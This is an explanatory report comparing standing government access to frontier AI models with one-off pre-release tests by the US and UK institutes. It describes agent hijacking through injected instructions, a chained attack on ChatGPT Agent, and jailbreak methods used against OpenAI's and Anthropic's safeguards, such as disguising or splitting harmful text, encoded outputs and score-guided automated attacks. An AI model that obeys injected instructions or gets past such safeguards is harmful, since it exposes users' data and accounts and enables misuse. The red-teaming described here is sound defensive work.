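# Standing Government Access to Frontier AI Models Compared with One-Off Pre-Release Tests

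## What is standing government access, and how does it differ from a pre-release test?

Under standing government access, a government institute keeps access to a company's artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the protections around them, between releases as well as before them. In a one-off pre-release test, the institute examines a near-final model for a fixed period shortly before release and then loses access. Standing access has developed around two bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their first joint tests, in late 2024, were short. In 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described longer collaborations with both institutes.

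### What the institutes test

The institutes test frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their day. UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute* describes them as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks. They can answer questions, write software and, when connected to software tools, work as agents that take a series of steps on a computer towards a goal. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, so a result for the checkpoint a tester received may not hold for the version released to the public.

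Safeguards are measures to prevent misuse of a model. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests; classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs for prohibited content; account monitoring; and bans on abusive users. A jailbreak is an input that gets around the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many different harmful requests. Searching for jailbreaks is a form of red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.

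A model's safeguards can make its capabilities hard to measure. If a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal training worked, but not how much the model knows. Developers therefore sometimes let testers measure capability directly by giving them a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training.

### The two institutes

The British institute came first. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that the prime minister had announced the institute on October 26, 2023, and that it would turn the government's Frontier AI Taskforce into a more permanent body (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It launched on November 2, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

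The UK government's founding paper for its AI Safety Institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The paper argued for a public body because, at the time, the companies that built the most advanced models ran most of the evaluations themselves, and no outsider could verify the results. It added that only governments could run evaluations bearing on national security, because these need very sensitive knowledge. It also set limits that still shape the debate about access. The institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions.

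On February 14, 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its focus, since its founding paper had listed biased outputs among its early priorities, although the minister responsible maintained that its work would not change. In July 2026, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), the government abolished the institute's parent department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

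The American institute followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI the industry's main federal contact for testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems.

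The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump decided in September 2026 to call the technology "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes that decision. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the centre's 2025 remit almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", so its formal tasks have so far stayed the same.

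### A one-off test, step by step

In late 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI released on December 5. The Claude results were the first the institutes had shared from parallel testing of one model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). In both exercises, the developer gave the institutes access, the institutes ran their tests and returned their findings, and the developer then released the model.

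Each developer gave the institutes access to a version of its model before release, for a limited period. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then named, reported in their joint account of the test that it also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. Staff worked around these faults by changing prompts and adding simple ways to recover from errors. They warned that a version better optimized for tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

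Staff began testing by running preliminary versions of the evaluations on a "development set" of tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for problems unrelated to the model's ability that had held it back. They adjusted the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set. With o1, some problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the development set, fixed what they could and ran everything again. A model that fails because a tool broke looks weaker than it is, and fixing such failures can take up much of a short test period.

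Many of the tasks tested the model as an agent. The institutes' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with its next action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and included the result in the next prompt. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. The institutes also used plain question-answering and had scientific experts examine the model at work. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISI with the cyber part of the o1 test, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

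CAISI's main cyber test, a set of 40 public hacking challenges, shows how much a result of this kind can establish. CAISI gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model 35 percent. The institutes estimated uncertainty from the spread of scores across tasks. For 40 pass-or-fail tasks and a 45 percent success rate, their method gives a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points, so the ten-point gap between the two scores is weak evidence by itself. The pattern of successes is stronger evidence, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

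The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards as well as its capabilities. CAISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. UK AISI added its own jailbreaks and found it could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* noted that this finding agreed with earlier research on other systems, and that providers may use other protections besides built-in safeguards.

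The institutes then gave their findings to the developers before each model's release. NIST published its summary of the Claude test four weeks after the model came out, and its summary of the o1 test thirteen days after o1 did. Neither summary mentions any change the developer made in response to the findings.

The developer alone decided whether to release a model. The institutes wrote in both reports that nobody should read the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate for release. OpenAI's own rule was that it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower on its risk scale once safeguards were in place. It published this rule in the o1 system card, the safety document that accompanied the model (OpenAI, 2024).

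In their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledged the limits of a short test. They expected users to find further techniques for improving the model's performance and to get past its safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had. They thought more robust conclusions would require more time and resources, more agent designs, and monitoring of the deployed model under realistic conditions. They also planned more extensive evaluations after release, "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies".

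### What the August 2024 agreements promised

Those agreements already provided for access after release. CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with each company on August 29, 2024, before either joint test. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described each memorandum as a framework for giving the institute access to a company's "major new models" "prior to and following" release. The institute would also do joint research with the companies on evaluating and reducing risks, and would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

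The idea goes back to November 2023, when governments and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic met at Bletchley to discuss testing new models. The chair's statement from that meeting, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), called for government tests of potentially harmful capabilities both before and after deployment. Lasting access was therefore part of the plan from the start, but the institutes carried out and published single pre-release tests first.

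The announcement did not define "major", though, and a developer that changes a model in small steps could fairly regard most of them as minor. It also did not specify how long access would last after release or what it would include. The companies said little about that period either. Waters, in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, quotes a statement by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcoming the chance for the institute to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment".

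Access "following" release also means little unless someone specifies what it includes. Once a model is public, an institute can use it as any customer can, and the comparison models in the 2024 tests were public versions. An institute does not need the developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its open release in June 2026. An agreement on post-release access is valuable when it provides what ordinary customers lack, such as a helpful-only version, details of the safeguards, or permission to attack them without losing the account.

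### Three things that "continuous" can mean

People who call for continuous testing can have quite different arrangements in mind, because the word covers at least three separate properties.

Duration is how long the institute has access to the developer's models. Access may last for a fixed period before a release or continue until one side ends it.

The trigger is the event that prompts a test. In 2024 it was an approaching release, on a date the developer chose. It could instead be any new version, a change to the safeguards, or the institute's wish to try a newly discovered attack on a model that has been public for months. The trigger is separate from the duration of access, so an institute with continuous access will still miss changes between major releases if it tests only at those releases.

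Depth is how far into the system the access reaches. At the shallow end, the tester sends prompts to the model and reads the replies. At the deep end, the developer supplies helpful-only versions, explains how its classifiers work, and switches off some safeguards so that the tester can attack the others one at a time. Before the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, UK AISI tested a near-final model and shared its results with CAISI. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made an early complaint about the depth of government testing. It argued that the access had probably been very shallow, and that users with more time and better techniques might bring out dangerous capabilities that such a tester had missed. The evidence that access was shallow was thin, mainly Anthropic's silence on the point. The institutes themselves wrote something close to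 the second claim about their test of the upgraded model a few months later.

Four arrangements differ on these dimensions as follows.

| Arrangement | How long access lasts | What triggers a test | How deep access goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off pre-release test | A fixed period before one release | The developer's release plan | Usually a near-final model, with anything more by negotiation |
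| Repeated tests at each release | A series of fixed periods with gaps between them | Each release that the developer submits | Much the same, though testers can reuse tools and earlier results |
| Rolling access | Open-ended | Any new version, or the institute's own decision | Whatever the interface exposes, from the public model to helpful-only versions |
| Testers permanently on site | Open-ended | None needed, since testers can follow the work as it happens | Employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents |

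Claude 3.5 Sonnet had something like the second arrangement in 2024. UK AISI tested it before its June release. Both institutes then tested the upgrade before its October release, using the June version as one of the comparison models. This gave the testers a baseline, but each test still depended on an upcoming release.

Rolling access, the technical form of standing access, is an interface that gives the institute access to each new model version without a new negotiation. It removes gaps in access, but an institute with a permanent connection and too few staff would still run few tests. The institute can only test what the developer makes available through the interface, which may exclude models that the company uses only internally.

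Testers on site could also see those models and the internal documents and discussions that explain how the company uses them. An embedded assessment is an evaluation by independent outsiders who have this kind of access. It is the deepest of the four and the most demanding for the developer, which has to show outsiders its commercial secrets and let them inside its security perimeter.

Real collaborations do not always fit a single category. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes red-teaming by UK AISI that ran for months, was not tied to any one launch, and included helpful-only models. This work was longer and deeper than the tests of 2024, but OpenAI did not describe an interface that would automatically provide every new version.

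## What did CAISI find when it tested OpenAI's agent in 2025?

In July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The flaws looked harmless at first, but CAISI's staff combined them with an attack on the AI model inside the product and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

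### Two kinds of weakness in one system

An agent is a model plus the software that gives it tools. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls this software "scaffolding". Manipulating a chatbot produces bad text, but an attacker who manipulates an agent can make it send an email, delete a file or run a program.

The scaffolding can have the same flaws as any other software, such as faulty login checks or memory management errors, which security engineers have dealt with for decades. The model adds risks that conventional software testing was not designed to find. CAISI sorted these into three groups: hostile data that reaches the model during training or use, backdoors planted in it, and harmful behavior by a model that nobody has tampered with.

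Agent hijacking belongs to the first group. An agent usually receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one combined input. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's emails, and one email tells the agent to forward the user's files to a stranger. The model may treat that text as a command. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, compares this to an old problem in computer security, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. It classifies hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of communicating with the agent directly.

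### The product and its defenses

ChatGPT Agent gave attackers many possible targets. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on July 17, the agent combined a visual browser running on a remote computer, a terminal for executing code, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. Users could log in to websites through the browser and let the agent work there. OpenAI acknowledged that a prompt injection could do more damage than in its earlier products, because the agent had access to more tools at once.

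OpenAI therefore built several layers of defense. It trained the model to ignore injected instructions and added automated monitors and filters. The agent asked the user to confirm certain actions, such as purchases, and paused on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. OpenAI also restricted the terminal's network access, and it switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract its contents.

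OpenAI's own tests suggest how much the agent's security depended on the outer layers. By itself, the model resisted 99.5 percent of attacks in a set of synthetic web pages. In the visual browser, it resisted 78 percent of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67 percent of attempts in which the agent had to fetch the data first. An earlier OpenAI agent had scored 75 percent on that last test. Several cybersecurity organizations, which OpenAI did not name, also tried prompt injections on the product during development.

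### From two harmless flaws to a working attack

CAISI had spent about a year evaluating what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as cyber and biology. Attacking a whole product was new to the partnership, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) calls it a preliminary step.

CAISI's team, which included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents, first used early access to ChatGPT Agent to understand the system's architecture. After the release, the team red-teamed the public version with help from ChatGPT Agent itself and found the two flaws.

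Both vulnerabilities were conventional software flaws, and CAISI initially thought that attackers could not exploit them because the product's other security measures blocked the way. On further analysis, the team bypassed those measures by adding an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about 50 percent of the time.

A successful attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. If the user had given the agent access to an email account, for example, the attacker might have been able to read their messages and send new ones in their name. OpenAI said the attack would have required a sophisticated attacker and certain circumstances, which it did not describe.

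Accounts differ on who wrongly dismissed the flaws at first. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the mistake to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI. The post is the better source because the article draws on it. In its account, the same people at CAISI who dismissed the flaws later went back to them.

Almost everything public about the case comes from OpenAI. CAISI (2025) confirmed in a statement that its work had led to concrete security improvements, but gave no technical details and referred readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the episode as a success, but it had little reason to invent a serious flaw in a product it had already released, so the main finding is credible. The 50 percent figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts behind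 it. OpenAI also did not say whether CAISI attacked the product again after the fix.

### What early access contributed, and what it did not

Only the first step, studying the architecture before release, depended on early access. OpenAI says this step gave the team an early understanding of the system, but does not claim it was the only way to gain that understanding. An outsider might have worked out some of it later from the public product.

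CAISI carried out the attack after release, when it no longer needed early access. It still needed permission because OpenAI's rules forbid users from bypassing the company's protective measures.

Time and familiarity mattered most when CAISI reconsidered the two flaws. A tester who had to file a report after the first assessment might have listed them as minor or left them out. CAISI's team had time to consider what else an attacker could combine them with. The team also knew the right technique, agent hijacking, because it had worked on it since at least January.

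The work may have taken little time, however. OpenAI says the collaboration took place in July, and it released the product in the middle of that month. If all the work took place in July, CAISI had the released version for about two weeks. The case is therefore stronger evidence for continued access after release, by people who already know the system, than for very long access. One case cannot show whether testers generally find more with longer access.

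### How CAISI measures hijacking

CAISI had published its method for testing agents against hijacking six months before ChatGPT Agent came out. It used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, to test agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging application Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task from its user and encounters text meant to divert it to a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

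CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding more dangerous malicious tasks. In one, the agent had to download and run a program from an untrusted address. In others, it had to send out large amounts of user data or email a personalized phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

The strongest known attack succeeded against the new Claude model only 11 percent of the time, but the strongest attack developed specifically for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI developed the new attacks using a random subset of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so the score did not simply reflect attacks tuned to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had developed them only for the workspace.

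A low success rate for old attacks can thus be a poor predictor of how well a model will resist attackers who have studied it. This is a reason to retest a model when attackers learn something new, even if the model has not changed.

CAISI also tested whether repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Across five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on a single attempt to 80 percent after 25 attempts at each.

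If an attack has probability *p* of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries, and one that works 5 percent of the time has a 72 percent chance. If every attack in CAISI's test had worked 57 percent of the time, each would have been almost certain to succeed at least once in 25 tries. The average success rate over 25 tries was only 80 percent, which implies that the attacks varied widely and that some kept failing however often the team repeated them.

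By the same formula, the attack chain against ChatGPT Agent, which succeeded 50 percent of the time, would have had an 88 percent chance of working at least once in three tries. That assumes the attacker could retry freely, but in practice a failed attempt might alert the user or trigger one of OpenAI's monitors.

Average success rates also don't show that some attacks do more harm than others. The attack that made the agent run a malicious script succeeded often and had severe consequences, since the script could enable further attacks. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argued that developers should still guard against it because a single success would do so much harm.

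### Agent testing since the ChatGPT Agent case

CAISI has continued to test agents for hijacking, mostly by comparing many models. In September 2025, NIST reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, later ran a much larger public competition, sponsored by UK AISI and several developers. CAISI helped design the analysis, and its staff co-authored the resulting paper. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

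Participants made 8,648 successful attacks and beat every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

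The rates do not directly measure real-world risk. Participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would often have to find out. But they had only one turn to influence the agent. The competition also tested models in simulated or purpose-built environments. These tests allowed a comparison of how easily different models follow hostile text, but they could not have revealed the conventional flaws in ChatGPT Agent, because those were in OpenAI's product.

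OpenAI has moved much of its own testing to automated attackers. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using them to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that hostile instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against its GPT-5.6 Sol model 3.77 percent of the time, compared with about 0.05 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat.

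OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further drop in the success rate of such hidden instructions, to 0.21 percent in OpenAI's internal test. Gray Swan separately tested the model with 1,810 attacks selected from competitions it held in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI's jump from 11 to 81 percent is a reason for caution, since attackers who study Astra itself may do considerably better.

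CAISI and OpenAI do not appear to have published another case like ChatGPT Agent's, in which government testers attacked a complete agent product and described a chain of flaws. The 2026 figures show that models have become harder to hijack, but they do not measure how often the software around those models contains flaws that could make a successful hijacking more damaging.

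## How did the two institutes test misuse safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Starting in May 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards that OpenAI had built to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. At Anthropic, both institutes attacked successive versions of the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude. In each case the testers reported the weaknesses they found, the company changed its safeguards, and the testers tried to break the new version.

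### Layers of protection

OpenAI uses layers of safeguards against biological misuse. ChatGPT Agent was the first release it treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level on OpenAI's risk scale that calls for extra protection. This was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In the innermost layer, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed, practical advice on research that could serve either peaceful or harmful ends. The next layer is a pair of automated checks. A fast classifier passes any text it identifies as being about biology to a slower reasoning model, called the monitor, which decides whether the user may see it. Together they check the user's messages, the agent's exchanges with outside tools, and the final answer. Finally, software and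 human experts look for users who seem to be trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans those users and may report extreme cases to law enforcement.

OpenAI's test results show why it did not rely on one layer. Without the other layers, the model gave unsafe answers to about 12 percent of an especially hard set of prompts. The classifier caught 96 percent of biology-related text, and the monitor caught 84 percent of the harmful material in a set of deliberately difficult examples. If the layers failed independently, roughly 2 percent of hard prompts would produce a harmful answer that got past both checks (0.12 × (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.16)). This is only an illustration, because the three figures come from different test sets. It also understates the risk from skilled attackers, who look for a method that makes all the layers fail at once.

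### Why safeguards change more often than models

A company can change the outer layers without changing the model. When someone reports a new jailbreak, OpenAI's staff check that it works and that the automated systems missed it. They may then patch those systems, update the content policy and the tests, and consider whether the model needs retraining. Retraining a large model is slow and can change unrelated behavior, but staff can retrain a small classifier or adjust its settings separately. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep adjusting its checks, because false alarms block legitimate users, such as biologists. It tuned the checks to miss as little as possible, and about a third of the monitor's alarms on the difficult examples were false.

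Safeguards can also stay the same while the model changes. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used the same classifier and monitor as ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reprinted their earlier test results in the GPT-5 system card instead of testing them again. But GPT-5 was the first model at this risk level that outside developers could build into their own products, so OpenAI added a way to tell a developer's individual users apart and block the malicious ones.

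The safeguards therefore have their own history of versions, separate from the model's.

### UK AISI's work with OpenAI

UK AISI began by testing o3, an earlier OpenAI model, with an early version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, its team found seven universal attacks. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, so the work on o3 let OpenAI start securing the agent sooner. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the agent's system card in July.

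CAISI also received prototypes of the system. Both institutes tested them with a set of harmful biological queries supplied by OpenAI and looked for ways to get the system to answer them. UK AISI had deeper access as part of a longer collaboration, and the findings OpenAI published came from UK AISI.

In its September 2025 account of the collaboration, OpenAI listed what it gave the British team:

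- Prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet made public.
- Helpful-only models.
- Its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, which sets out where OpenAI draws the line between permitted and prohibited answers.
- The monitor's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it reaches a verdict. When an attack failed, testers could read why the monitor had caught it and change the attack accordingly.
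- The option of having chosen protections switched off, including the account bans that would otherwise have kept interrupting the work.

UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week from May until after the GPT-5 release in August, and UK AISI's testers worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff on particular problems. OpenAI also built special configurations for later tests based on earlier findings.

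By the end, UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of these led OpenAI to change the product's software, correct how it enforced its policies, or train its classifiers further. OpenAI also turned a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks into a test for the monitors, to measure whether each change had helped. UK AISI had found these jailbreaks partly by hand and partly with automated attacks.

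Testing the whole product was especially useful because it let UK AISI find configuration flaws that allowed harmful material to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not help if the text never reached it, and a tester with access only to the classifier could not have found these flaws.

### How hard the attacks became

Both institutes tested GPT-5 before its release, CAISI under a newly signed agreement that covered evaluations before and after deployment. They examined the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities as well as its safeguards. UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the output of all but one, which got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card, so the release did not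 depend on fixing every known jailbreak.

Full bypasses seem to have been rare. FAR.AI, a research organization that spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5, also found a possible way past the monitoring, but the quality of the answers fell substantially. UK AISI had far more inside information than an ordinary attacker, so its success does not mean a criminal would have found the same attack.

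OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. Towards the end of the collaboration, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques. Developing it also triggered a large number of moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

This conclusion depends on the bans working. UK AISI's testers had the bans switched off, so they counted the flags but did not have to get around any bans. OpenAI tested banning separately by sending two days of traffic from its red-teamers to the staff who review suspicious accounts, and the staff banned the accounts. That is reassuring, but these testers were not necessarily trying to hide. OpenAI listed multiple accounts and returning banned users among the weaknesses that an attacker might exploit.

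### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The work at Anthropic centered on one layer, the Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons agents. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from these rules.

The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. When Anthropic invited the public to break the system for a reward, participants found one universal jailbreak.

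Anthropic supports the classifiers with other measures. It exempts some users from the restrictions after checking their organizations and security practices, pays rewards for universal jailbreaks, and hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new attacks or stolen login details.

### What the institutes did at Anthropic

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes work that began with consultations and grew over about a year into continuing access. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. They kept receiving new versions as Anthropic improved the system, and they found weaknesses before and after deployment.

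Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack against an unprotected model, then refine it against stronger and stronger defenses. They could also compare the answers an attack produced with those of helpful-only versions. An attack that gets past a classifier but produces a vague or garbled answer is less dangerous than one that produces what the unprotected model would have written.

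The company also shared details of how the safeguards worked, the vulnerabilities it already knew about, its internal safeguards reports, and the specific requests it prohibited. Testers therefore did not have to rediscover known problems or guess which requests were not allowed.

The most unusual resource was direct access to the classifiers' scores. A classifier scores each text for how harmful it looks and flags the text if the score is too high. An ordinary attacker learns only whether an attempt got through, while a tester who sees the score also learns whether a failed attempt came close and can improve the attack step by step.

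The institutes found several kinds of weakness in the safeguards. Some attacks used hidden instructions to mislead the classifiers, while others disguised harmful text or split it into pieces that looked harmless. The testers also built an automated system that repeatedly improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its safeguards when it published its account in September 2025.

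The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. If it had only trained the classifiers to recognize that particular disguise, attackers might have switched to a similar one.

Anthropic did not describe the new structure at the time. In January 2026 it introduced a second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++, that addressed similar weaknesses. The original system judged inputs and outputs separately, so an attacker could set up a code in the input and receive a harmless-looking answer written in it. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the input and output together. This cut successful attacks by more than half in human red-teaming but used 50 percent more compute.

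To reduce computing costs, Anthropic added a probe as a first check. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the internal signals Claude already produces while processing a conversation. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check, which combines a probe with the larger classifier. The final system added about 1 percent to computing costs and refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

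Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, counted an attack as universal only if it produced answers to all eight target queries that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The institutes' finding may have contributed to this redesign, since the weaknesses are so similar. But Anthropic did not credit the institutes when it announced the second generation, and did not say whether the redesign was the restructuring it had mentioned in September.

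### The two arrangements compared

Both companies published their accounts on September 12, 2025. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the companies had provided "non-public tooling and safeguard details" and referred readers to their posts for further details.

| | OpenAI with UK AISI | Anthropic with CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
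| Start | May 2025 | Consultations that became continuing access over about a year, up to September 2025 |
| Object | The full set of safeguards against biological misuse, on o3, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Successive Constitutional Classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Access | Safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models, policy guidance, the monitor's reasoning, protections switched off on request | Safeguard prototypes, models with different levels of protection, technical documents, known vulnerabilities, live classifier scores |
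| Rhythm | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact in critical phases, with frequent technical discussions |
| Findings | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, and seven universal attacks by mid-July | Several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, with no published total |
| Fixes | Changes to product software and policy enforcement, and further classifier training | Patches, better detection, and restructured safeguards |

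Progress is easier to check in OpenAI's account because it gives numbers and a timetable. Anthropic's is more specific about the types of weakness, but it refers to "government red-teamers" without identifying which institute found which weaknesses. Neither company published a success rate for a fixed set of attacks before and after the fixes. The claim that the safeguards improved therefore depends on the companies' descriptions and the testers' judgment.

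### What has continued since 2025

UK AISI's later results support the view that strong safeguards had become harder to break. In December 2025, the technology news site UKTN (2025) wrote that the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a roughly 40-fold increase in the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested, and the level of protection differed between companies.

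New attack methods soon overcame the better defenses. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, a system is no longer protected by the hours of expert effort a jailbreak would otherwise take.

After a year of work on biological safeguards, the work with OpenAI expanded to cyber misuse. The GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, lists separate cyber evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI. UK AISI also tested the model's safeguards against malicious hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

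OpenAI has since made retesting routine. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch after February 2026. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the new system against all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that old weaknesses had not returned. The model itself refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post does not mention either institute, although the earlier jailbreaks presumably include some that UK AISI found.

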